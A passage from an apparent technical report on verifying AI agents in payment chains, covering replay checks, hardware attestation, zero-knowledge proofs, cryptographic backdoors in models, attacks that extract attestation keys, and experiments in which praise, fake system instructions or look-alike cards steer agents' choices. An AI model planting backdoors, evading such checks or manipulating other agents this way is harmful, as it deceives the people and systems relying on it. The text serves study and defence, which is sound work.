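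Zhou's *chain verifiability* theorem generalises this case. If one agent in a chain is unverifiable, it may have run any model and produced any output. The next agent takes that output as its input, so replaying the next agent shows only that it processed the input faithfully. The same applies to every agent after it, so nobody can trace the later outputs back to the person who started the chain, even if every later agent passes its own check. A missing ledger record has the same effect, because the verifier has no authentic input to replay.

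Zhou recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and the least repeatable ones at the end, where nothing depends on them. If an unverifiable agent has to come earlier, a person can review its output, a trusted execution environment can attest to it, or a second run can confirm it. Otherwise, the ledger should mark the break in verification so that it is visible to later agents.

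The theorem concerns tracing a result to its source, but a result can also be checked in other ways. For example, the paying company could compare the $50,000 with the price in its supply contract and find the error without knowing anything about the pricing agent.

An unbroken chain shows that the declared models ran on the recorded inputs, but it does not guarantee a good result. If a declared model followed instructions hidden in a customer's e-mail, it would probably follow them again on replay, and the outputs would match. The ledger could help an investigator find where the instructions entered, but only after the model had followed them.

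### Backdoors in the declared model

Replay checks behaviour against the declared model, so it would not detect a fault that a dishonest developer had built into that model before anyone signed anything.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's answer on inputs prepared with a secret key. The company can now sell applicants a service that alters the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

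One of the paper's constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects a manifest. The company adds a signature check to the model and keeps the private key. The model gives the answer the company wants when the least significant digits of an input encode a valid signature, and otherwise answers as before. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model's answer differs from the original's.

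If Northfield's model had such a backdoor, the auditor could test it on a million payments and find nothing. The model's hash would match, because the backdoor was already there when the auditor computed the hash. Replay would also succeed. The bounded divergence theorem would still be correct, since practically no ordinary prompts trigger the backdoor, but an attacker with the key could send prompts that do.

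Goldwasser and colleagues also consider testers who can inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Their proofs for this case cover only two simple types of model built on random features, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest developer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honest one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to a class of deep networks, for which even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell the two apart. These networks need a fixed random first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor squeeze distances too much, and whole-number inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that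 one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

Neither proof about inspecting weights covers the language models that agents use. That limit hardly helps the payment agent, which never sees Northfield's weights and can only send requests. All of these results concern what a dishonest developer could do, and they give no reason to think any particular agent has a backdoor.

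### Defences against backdoors

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers correctly on most inputs but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of them. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then for the sum of the two answers. Because these three sums are randomised, repeating this with a new *u* each time and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program gets *x* + *y* itself wrong. The paper proves that related methods can remove backdoors from models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees, but nobody has such a formula for reading an invoice.

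Another defence examines each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which an attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, and a defender must then recognise that trigger. The defender can win if the model comes from a class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works in every case for general circuits of manageable size. Large neural networks can express such circuits, so this negative result probably applies to them in the worst case.

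A defender has a better chance of detecting a backdoor if the attacker can only corrupt training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If ordinary training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with similar examples can train another model to recognise it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the backdoored models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models did so with 85% to 93%. With a rule as complex as a cryptographic key, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's guarantee assumes access to the weights, neither of which the payment agent has. The result also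 does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process, with random numbers that the developer didn't choose. Proving that the training was done correctly would take considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof wouldn't help a customer who relies on the developer to design the procedure. They also consider training the model further, but their signature-based backdoors can survive that. Adding noise to inputs, another defense they consider, works only if the user knows roughly how much a triggered input differs from a normal one.

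Even with a test result for Northfield's agent, the paying company still needs some trust in whoever trained the model. It can reduce the trust it needs by limiting the effects the agent's answers can have.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

*Rice's theorem* (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) gives "stays within its refund limit" as an example. A verifier therefore has no test that works for every agent's program to establish in advance whether it will ever exceed a spending limit.

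A program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and pay out a million dollars if it finds one. It stays within its limit only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses a version of this program in which the forbidden act is opening a safe. An algorithm that could clear every safe program, and no unsafe ones, could also identify every computation that never finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

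Pérez-Acle adds that violations of a prohibition are easier to confirm than compliance. If a program ever breaks a prohibition, anyone who watches it long enough will see the violation. But no checkable set of rules can approve every program that obeys the prohibition and reject every program that doesn't. For a duty such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed.

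Zhou uses Rice's theorem to argue that an agent can't have maximum capability, performance and security together. He calls the argument informal and conjectures that a formal proof exists. Part of it does follow from the theorem: no general method can determine in advance whether an agent that can run arbitrary code will produce safe output. Zhou also claims that full verification leaves at most half of the available computing power for useful work. That claim rests instead on the assumption that the only general way to confirm a model's output is to run the model again. This may be right for checking whether the declared model wrote an invoice, but checking the invoice's total only requires adding up its lines, which takes almost no computation.

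The theorem leaves a good deal open:

- A verifier can prove that a particular program is safe, especially if the programmer wrote it with a proof in mind.
- A time limit makes every such question decidable. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must still spend nearly the whole limit on some programs, and checking every input is hopeless in practice. A model that reads only 200 letters and spaces has about 10^286 possible inputs.
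- Hard cases may be rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs more than typical ones.
- A gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, provided it has some freedom over the cases in between.

McCann avoids Rice's theorem by judging each action instead of the program. In his programming model, an agent can't send a payment itself. It can only produce a short record of the payment it proposes, and a separate program allows the payment, refuses it or refers it to a person. The theorem doesn't apply to a question such as whether 50,000 is at most 60,000, and the separate program can always answer it, whatever model wrote the proposal.

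### Proving that one action meets a policy

McCann's method works for a company that controls the software through which its agent acts. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent convince outsiders by attaching to each important action a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies an agreed policy.

Gabbay first translates the policy into arithmetic in which zero means "true" and any positive number means "false". The equation *a* = *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)², which is zero only when *a* and *b* are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is. A range check gives zero if a number is within the allowed limits and one otherwise.

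Gabbay mentions agents that approve invoices but doesn't work out a policy for one. Suppose the paying company's policy is that an invoice may be for at most $60,000 and must go to one of Northfield's two approved accounts, numbered 17 and 42 to keep the arithmetic short. The policy holds when

range check(amount ≤ 60,000) + (account − 17)² × (account − 42)² = 0

| Amount | Account | Calculation | Result |
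|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 42 | 0 + 625 × 0 = 0 | Allowed |
| $50,000 | 43 | 0 + 676 × 1 = 676 | Refused |
| $70,000 | 42 | 1 + 625 × 0 = 1 | Refused |

In Gabbay's scheme, the system's operator sets the policy and a compiler turns it into equations like this one. The agent or a separate prover then produces a proof that the equations hold for the proposed action. The receiver checks the proof with an approved verification key and refuses the action if the check fails. The certificate records the policy, the compiler version, the action and the proof system's settings, so an auditor can later see which rules applied.

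If the receiver can see the amount and the account, it can do this calculation itself and needs no proof. A proof is useful when some of the data is private. Say the company's bank wants to know that this month's payments to all suppliers total at most $200,000, but the company won't reveal who its suppliers are. The payment agent can prove in zero knowledge that a hidden list of payments, including this one, adds up to a total within the limit. The proof would also have to tie the list to a record the agent can't edit, such as a hash the company published earlier. Otherwise the agent could leave payments out.

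Such a proof removes most of the premises in the opening table for the condition it covers. The receiver doesn't need to know who audited the agent, which model it runs or whether that model has a backdoor. A backdoored model could still propose a payment to account 43, but nobody could produce a valid proof for that payment under this policy.

Gabbay states that the proof covers only the compiled formal claim. A buggy compiler could translate "at most" as "at least", and whoever sets up the proof system could choose unsafe parameters. Gabbay has not yet published a full implementation or measurements of how long the proofs take.

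### Writing the right policy

The invoice policy above has several holes. A dishonest agent could split a $90,000 bill into two of $45,000 and prove that each is within the limit. It could bill the same order twice. If the amount field contains a number without a currency, 60,000 could mean dollars or pounds. The company can add a monthly total, a list of used order numbers and a currency field, but only if someone notices each hole first.

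A policy can also refer to facts that no proof establishes. The rule "pay only for goods that have arrived" is implemented as "pay only if the warehouse record is marked as delivered", and a clerk can mark the wrong record. If a fraudster persuades the accounts department to add account 99 to the approved list, the agent will produce valid proofs for payments to the fraudster.

Some requirements may never be expressible as equations. A company can set a price limit, but it would struggle to define a fair price or specify when an agent should stop and ask a person. For those requirements, it has to rely on tests, references and past conduct, so it must again assume that the examination was sound and that the agent hasn't changed since.

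## Prototypes that tie a manifest to the running agent

The payment agent has Northfield's signed manifest and the auditor's March result, but it still needs evidence that they describe the agent now answering. Developers have built prototypes for this using trusted execution environments (TEEs), replay verification and zero-knowledge proofs. Each covers a different part of the agent, and the time they take ranges from milliseconds to minutes.

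### Signed hardware reports

A TEE encrypts its part of the machine's memory and keeps out even the machine's administrator. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how such hardware convinces someone at a distance. With Northfield's agent inside, it would go like this:

1. When the agent's program starts, the hardware hashes its initial code and configuration. The result is called the *measurement*.
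2. The payment agent sends a new nonce.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with its attestation key.
4. The payment agent follows a certificate chain from that key to the manufacturer, checks the nonce, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

Northfield could publish the expected measurement in its signed manifest. A match would then show that Northfield runs the program it named, but that program could still be bad. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes this as "code identity, not benignity". The measurement indicates good code only if someone has audited the source and others can build exactly the same program from it.

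The report also has to come from the machine the customer is connected to. Otherwise, Northfield could use a compliant machine to produce reports and a different one to serve customers. To prevent this, the TEE can include the key of its encrypted connection in the signed report, so that the report applies only to that connection.

The hardware takes the measurement at the start, so a plugin the agent loads later usually doesn't change the measurement. The measured program would have to refuse new plugins or record them.

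### A guardrail the customer can check

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a TEE to prove something narrower. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's messages or actions. Many developers claim to use one, and customers can't check. In this design, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles everything that goes into or out of the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper, and the developer loads the private agent afterwards. For each request *x* and reply *r*, the signed report includes

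*d* = *H*(*x*, *r*)

The customer hashes the request and the reply and compares the result with *d*. A match shows that this reply came through the measured wrapper.

Jin and colleagues built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 trials and the reply in another 100, and the checks caught every change. The TEE slowed the guardrails and the replies by 25% to 38%, which the paper summarises as 34%. Producing a report took 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, while one that could run the agent without a TEE cost $0.0104. It cost more mainly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in memory.

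A customer could receive an unsafe reply with a valid proof, because the guardrail makes mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, caught 54% of the unsafe content in their experiment, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. The guardrail's code is also public, so a dishonest developer can test outputs against it until an unsafe one gets through. And because the TEE doesn't measure the agent, an agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text prompts, and they state that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

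The language model also ran outside the TEE. The agent used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's servers, so the report covered the code that called the model but not the model itself.

### Running the audit inside the hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put the model in the TEE as well. Their protocol lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and keeps the test questions from the developer:

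1. A TEE creates a key pair and puts the public key in a signed report. The developer and the auditor check the report, then encrypt the model and the tests with that key.
2. The TEE runs the tests and signs a record with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, along with the result. The record goes into a transparency log.
3. When the developer later offers the model to customers, another TEE hashes the model it has received and stops if the hash doesn't match the audit record. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

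If Northfield's auditor had worked this way in March, the payment agent would have evidence that the test took place and that the same model is answering today, but no evidence of the test's quality.

The prototype ran the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. Nitro Enclaves can't use graphics processors (GPUs), so the model ran on four ordinary processor cores with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times, but by their own prices that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor *outside* a TEE. They expect an overhead of about five times on GPUs that support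 TEEs.

Schnabl and colleagues' protocol lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that the first was made from the second. The record is accurate, but the audit result a customer reads describes a noticeably different model from the one deployed. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly in the TEE, and the uncompressed one answered 58.9% correctly on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compression and a shorter context.

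Also, the benchmarks tested only the model. To test Northfield's agent, the auditor would also have to load the agent's program, instructions and tools.

### Stolen attestation keys

An attacker who extracts a processor's attestation key can sign a report with any measurement. In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which a small device on the machine's memory connection exposes secrets to the attacker. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the processor always encrypting the same data at the same address in the same way, which leaks patterns in the encrypted memory.

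The TEE.fail attack works on current server memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that its discoverers extracted secret attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status". They could then also run AI software on Nvidia GPUs without TEE protection, and the signed reports still passed verification.

Intel and AMD have treated such physical attacks as outside what these products are designed to resist. A proper fix needs new memory-encryption hardware. *TEE Anchor* adds that machines in guarded data centres are safer because the attacker has to install the device by hand.

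That answer is less adequate for the payment agent than for a company that rents a server and fears intruders. The payment agent uses the report to check on Northfield, and if the machine is in Northfield's office, Northfield can open the case. A report from a machine in a large cloud provider's data centre is better evidence, provided the payment agent can verify that the machine is there.

Open networks are the most vulnerable. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap attack took 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join one blockchain's test network and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. They advise open networks to restrict who can join as a trusted node. ERC-8004 lets any account act as a validator and lists TEE reports as one validation method,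 so the same advice seems to apply.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An update can't repair a chip whose root secret has leaked, because an attacker with the secret can also derive keys for the updated version.

I would still count a TEE report as good evidence against a remote intruder or a careless operator, but much weaker evidence against an operator who owns the machine and has $50,000 to gain.

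### Running the model again

Replay verification needs no special hardware in principle, but a model can give different answers to the same request even with all deliberate randomness switched off.

The cause is rounding. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and may add the parts in a different order each time. With three digits of precision, the order matters:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

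100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first line, each 0.4 is lost to rounding. In the second, they are first added to make 0.8, which rounds up. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference like this can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that word may change too.

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) remove the variation by fixing the order of the additions, the type of GPU, the software versions and the random seed. They tested their own product on 1,000 prompts. Over 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, every output was identical, and the model ran only about 1.8% slower than usual. They found one unplanned source of variation, faulty memory, and removed it by turning on error correction.

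No outputs matched between an H100 and the older A100. Alves and colleagues hashed the model's internal scores together with its text, and the scores differed by about one ten-millionth, so much of the text may have been the same. Even so, a check for exact equality would reject an honest operator whose verifier used a different GPU model.

Like AgentChain, EigenAI backs the check with deposits and a fixed period for challenges. The operator publishes encrypted copies of the request and the answer. If anyone challenges the answer, a committee reruns the request, and the operator loses its deposit unless at least two thirds of the committee, weighted by deposits, get the same output. If *π* is the chance of a challenge, *G* the gain from cheating and *S* the deposit, cheating loses money on average when

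*πS* > (1 − *π*)*G*, or *π* > *G* / (*G* + *S*)

A $200,000 deposit makes a false $50,000 invoice unprofitable if the chance of a challenge exceeds 20%. But the committee members use TEEs to decrypt the requests, so a stolen attestation key could expose customers' data here too.

### How repeatable commercial models are

Most agents use commercial models over the internet, where the customer can't choose the GPU. Zhou measured how closely nine of these models, from seven companies, repeat themselves. He sent each prompt ten times with randomness at its lowest setting, across six kinds of task, and made 15,120 comparisons between outputs. (The paper mentions 100 prompts, but its total of 5,400 calls works out at 60 per model.)

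| Model | Average character match between repeats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |
| *Two different models* | *0.114* |

Newer models have replaced most of these, so the spread of scores matters more than the ranking. The low scores are also partly due to comparing answers position by position. If one answer begins "Payment received" and the other "The payment was received", the added "The" shifts every word after it, and few positions match. A measure of shared words gave 0.71 for repeated runs of one model and 0.32 for different models.

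The average match between two *different* models, 0.114, is above Zhou's pass mark of 0.10 for prose, so a substitute with an average score would pass. The paper mistakenly describes 0.114 as "well below" the pass mark.

A higher pass mark instead fails many honest models. The mark that best separates the models in this data is 0.146, for which Zhou reports a Youden's index of 0.572. That index equals 1 minus the sum of two error rates, the share of honest repeats that fail and the share of substitutes that pass, so the two rates must add up to about 43%. If substitutes pass only 2% of the time, as Zhou estimates, then honest models fail about 41% of the time. At that rate, an honest model would pass ten independent checks in a row about once in 200 attempts. Zhou's combined test, which fails an output if any one of four measures is too low, can only raise the failure rate for honest models.

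The bound on undetected differences requires an unbroken run of passes, and therefore suits a model like Claude Haiku 4.5 but hardly any of the others. For the rest, a verifier would have to learn how often the declared model fails its own replay and look for a change in that rate.

### Attacks that the author chose

Zhou also tested whether replay detects a maliciously altered replacement model. He trained versions of three open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, to misbehave on a hidden trigger, and ran them in place of the originals. Ten prompts were enough to detect the swap 99% of the time, and the detection rate was at least 90% in all 357 configurations. But the altered models' ordinary answers had a match score of only 0.057 with the originals', lower than the score for models from two different companies. An attacker who trained the replacement to imitate the original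 on ordinary prompts would be harder to catch, and Zhou leaves that case open.

A larger experiment put all his checks to work in a pipeline of five agents, in which a coordinator passed a research task to agents that searched, analysed, wrote and reviewed. The agents made real calls to Claude models. In 90 runs without an attack, which included 630 tool calls, the checks raised no false alarm. Zhou then staged seven attacks, and the checks detected all of them:

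| Attack | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| An agent uses an extra tool | The tool is missing from the certified list |
| Someone replaces a tool's code | The tool hash changes |
| An agent uses a cheaper model | Its name differs from the one in the certificate |
| An agent without a valid certificate joins | The certificate chain fails |
| An agent delegates too many levels down | The limit in the certificate |
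| Someone edits the ledger | The chain of hashes breaks |
| An agent returns an attacker's text as its own | Replay |

Only the last attack needed replay to detect it, and it was easy to detect because the attacker's text had a match of 0.00 with the model's real answer, against a pass mark of 0.85 for that agent. The seven attacks did not include a false account number in an otherwise correct message. The check caught the cheaper model by its name, so an operator who lied about the name would have passed it.

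The same person designed the defences and the attacks, so detecting all seven attacks mostly shows that the software works as designed. Zhou reports that two existing tools, OAuth and OpenTelemetry, detected none of them. OAuth manages logins and OpenTelemetry records what programs do, and neither was built to detect these attacks.

The timings are more informative. On a computer with an Apple M2 chip, checking a basic certificate took 97 microseconds. Checking one that hides some of its fields took 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long but still less than a typical tool call, which takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. In the five-agent pipeline, all the routine checks added 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. With 20 agents the checks took 30 milliseconds, though that test used simulated tools. None of these figures includes replay, which takes roughly as much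 computation as running the model the first time.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets others verify a computation without rerunning it or trusting the processor that ran it. The operator runs a program and produces a proof that the program with a given hash turned certain inputs, some of them hidden, into a given output. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce, especially for a large language model. Alves and colleagues write that proving one full pass through such a model takes "minutes to hours", even with specialised hardware.

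Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, therefore prove the agent's own program and leave the model out. Their system, BAID, is meant to show that the right person is operating the right agent:

1. The agent proves that the face in front of the camera matches its registered owner's.
2. It proves that its configuration file matches a hash on a blockchain.
3. At each turn of the conversation, it proves that all the earlier proofs were valid, that the model's reply came from a named server, and that its program handled the reply correctly.

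Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder steps and still produce a valid final proof. A seller's agent, for example, couldn't skip its payment approval.

Lin and colleagues measured the cost on a computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Step | Running the program | Producing the proof | Checking the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
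| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Proving a three-turn conversation takes about 163 seconds, while the computation itself takes less than a tenth of a second. An appendix to the paper states that proofs stay the same size however long the conversation is, but the measured proofs grow by about 250 kilobytes per turn. At that rate, the final proof for a 100-turn conversation would be about 25 megabytes.

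Zhou gives a different figure for BAID, about 120 seconds to prove a complete pass through a model with seven billion parameters. Lin and colleagues report no such measurement. Their system sends the prompt to a company such as OpenAI and proves that the company's server sent the reply. It doesn't prove the model's computation, so only the company knows which model produced the reply. The claim that Zhou's proofs are 690 times faster therefore compares proofs of different things, and the source of the 120-second figure is unclear.

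The face check also has a gap, because its proof doesn't show that a camera took a picture. A neural network turns the camera image into a list of 128 numbers, and the proof covers only the comparison of that list with the stored one. It seems that an intruder who controls the machine and can read the stored list could submit a copy of it in place of the new list and get a perfect match.

Zhou's proof is quick because it shows only that two hidden texts match closely enough to pass. It takes 174 milliseconds to generate for texts of about 1,000 characters and 1.3 milliseconds to check. This would let Northfield pass a replay check without showing its customers' invoices to the verifier. But the proof doesn't show that the second text came from the declared model, so the verifier has to trust whoever did the rerun.

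### Tools on other servers

Northfield's agent asks its bank's server whether a payment has arrived, and all of these methods have difficulty with that step.

| | TEE report | Replay | BAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Covered if the model runs inside the TEE | Covered within the limits of the comparison | Not covered |
| Agent's own code | Covered as loaded at the start | Covered only where the verifier reruns it | Covered |
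| Prompt | Covered if the report includes its hash | Covered by the signed record | Covered |
| Tool on another server | At most, which server the agent called | The recorded answer, taken as given | Which server sent the answer |
| Whom the verifier must trust | The hardware's maker, whoever has physical access, and the code's auditor | Whoever reruns the model | The model's provider and the web's certification authorities |

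Suppose the bank's server wrongly answers that the $50,000 has not arrived, and Northfield's agent sends a second invoice. The agent ran the code in the report, called the right server, and drew the correct conclusion from the answer, so its TEE report would still be valid. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, therefore places external tools outside the trusted boundary.

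Replay is also difficult when the agent calls tools. If the verifier uses the bank's recorded answer, it repeats the error. If it asks the bank again, it may get a different answer for a legitimate reason, such as a payment that has arrived since. Some tools also can't be called twice safely, because rerunning "pay this invoice" would pay it again. EigenAI lets a request include a hash of the tool outputs it used, which at least prevents anyone from changing them later unnoticed. Signed records of the calls themselves are still future work.

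The bank could run its service in its own TEE and sign each answer. The survey describes agents in separate TEEs that check one another's reports before sharing data or accepting results. Northfield can't arrange this alone, because each company behind a tool would have to publish code that others can measure, and a bank has little reason to do that for one supplier's invoicing agent. Asking the bank only to sign its answers, without a TEE, is a smaller request. A signature wouldn't make an answer right, but when the second invoice turned out to be a mistake, Northfield could show that the bank's server had caused it.

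## Experiments on false manifests and on the limits of test results

A signature can show which company gave a wrong answer, but only afterwards. Before that, a calling agent has to choose whom to deal with, usually by giving the candidates' manifests to a language model. A false manifest does harm at this stage only if its words change the model's choice. Several experiments have tested whether this happens.

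### Praise, false claims and the choice of agent

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, a request and two tool listings, and required them to call one of the tools. In the main comparison, one listing also contained four uncheckable phrases of praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". The praise raised that tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points.

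A checkable fact, such as the resolution of the forecast grid, helped a tool about as much as a single superlative. In an earlier exploratory experiment, adding invented statistics and endorsements to the praise made almost no difference. So if Northfield pasted "independently audited, 97% correct" into its description, a model like these would probably give the line no more weight than "world-class". The caller's ordinary software would have to check the auditor's signature and remove the agents that fail before the model reads anything.

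Praise also caused wrong choices, but only when the tools differed in a numeric limit. Neither model picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. When the weaker tool's limit was too low for the task, nano picked it in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with praise. In the worst case, nano sent a 300-megabyte file to a tool with a 5-megabyte limit, rather than one with a 2-gigabyte limit, in half of the trials without praise and 80% with praise.

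A better format solves part of the problem. When the descriptions gave the limits in prose and praised the weaker tool, nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time. Putting the limits in separate fields raised this to 75%, and also removing the praise raised it to 88%. The skill entries on an A2A card have a name, description, tags and examples but no field for limits, so publishers have to put them in the text. Wang calls the results provisional because independent ratings of the phrases are incomplete and the main study covers only two small models. In the exploratory work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to sales language less than half as strongly as DeepSeek-V3 did.

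The same tendency appears with agent cards. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, copied the card of a flight-booking agent, gave the copy a different address and varied the wording. They asked GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model to choose an agent for 106 booking requests. When one description was upbeat and the other negative, the models chose the upbeat one about 98% of the time, but no supplier would publish a negative description. When the two were similar in tone, they still chose the more positive one 84% of the time. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description led GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to use it up to ten times as often.

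Some models resist manipulation much better than others. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents order from restaurants. Some restaurants' descriptions contained invented awards and reviews, scare stories about competitors, or fake system instructions. None of these had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest restaurant when its description contained fake instructions.

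All the models in that market were also biased toward the first offer they received, which they accepted in 60% to 100% of cases. They almost never accepted the third. A dishonest seller could therefore gain a lot just by answering quickly, and checking its manifest would not prevent this.

These experiments mostly test one choice at a time, while real buyers can learn from past dealings. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and buyers rated the sellers. One party secretly controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. It took less than 5% of the revenue when it controlled three sellers, and only 10% to 17% when it controlled nine. The buyers, which ran on newer models, increasingly declined suspicious offers, but this also reduced trade from about ten bids a round to six. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings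 while the false ones' ratings fell to about half that level, yet the buyers didn't use this difference consistently. Adding a program that made the buyers more sceptical cut the deceptive sellers' share by about 30% in one setting.

### Look-alike cards

An impostor can also copy a genuine card almost exactly. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can pick the original from among near copies. Each copy differed from the original in one detail, such as a letter from another alphabet in the name, an altered web address or a version number one step higher. Overall, the five models tested chose a copy in about 82% of trials.

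This sounds like a very effective attack, but a model that picked one of ten cards at random would choose a copy 90% of the time. The follow-up test with fewer copies gives much the same picture:

| Copies beside the original | Random choice picks a copy | Models picked a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 76% |
| 5 | 83% | 87% |
| 7 | 88% | 95% |

The models were mostly guessing, because nothing on two cards marked 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 shows which one is genuine. Li and colleagues also wrote stricter instructions that tell the model to check for a valid signature from the publisher, but their card template has no signature field.

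A signature would solve this problem for a payment agent that already holds Northfield's key, because the agent's software can discard every copy before the model sees the cards. If the agent lacks the key, an attacker can improve the odds that the model picks a copy by publishing more of them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also mention a testbed study, *Agent card poisoning* (Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar, 2026), in which manipulated cards redirected callers to an attacker's server.

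### An honest-looking card with a dishonest agent behind it

Li and colleagues also tested a problem that signatures don't solve. In A2A's official demo, a host agent passes work to three other agents. They replaced one of the three with an agent whose card advertised ordinary functions. Its actual instructions were to invent every answer, multiply all figures by a factor between 100 and 1,000, and add a banner labeling the data as fabricated.

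The system did not detect the false agent in any trial. Its score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. These losses of between a fifth and a third are roughly what one would expect if one agent in three gave useless answers and nobody corrected them.

The demonstration software does not seem to have compared an agent's answers with its card, so a system with even a simple check might do better. A host could at least have looked for the banner, but a real fraudster would leave it out and change the figures less.

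Li and colleagues recommend cryptographically binding an agent's identity to its capabilities. That would help if the false agent used an undeclared tool and the verifier could see its tools. In this experiment, however, the agent needed only different instructions, so a certificate covering its tools would still have matched. The operator could also have signed the card with a genuine key.

### Screening cards before use

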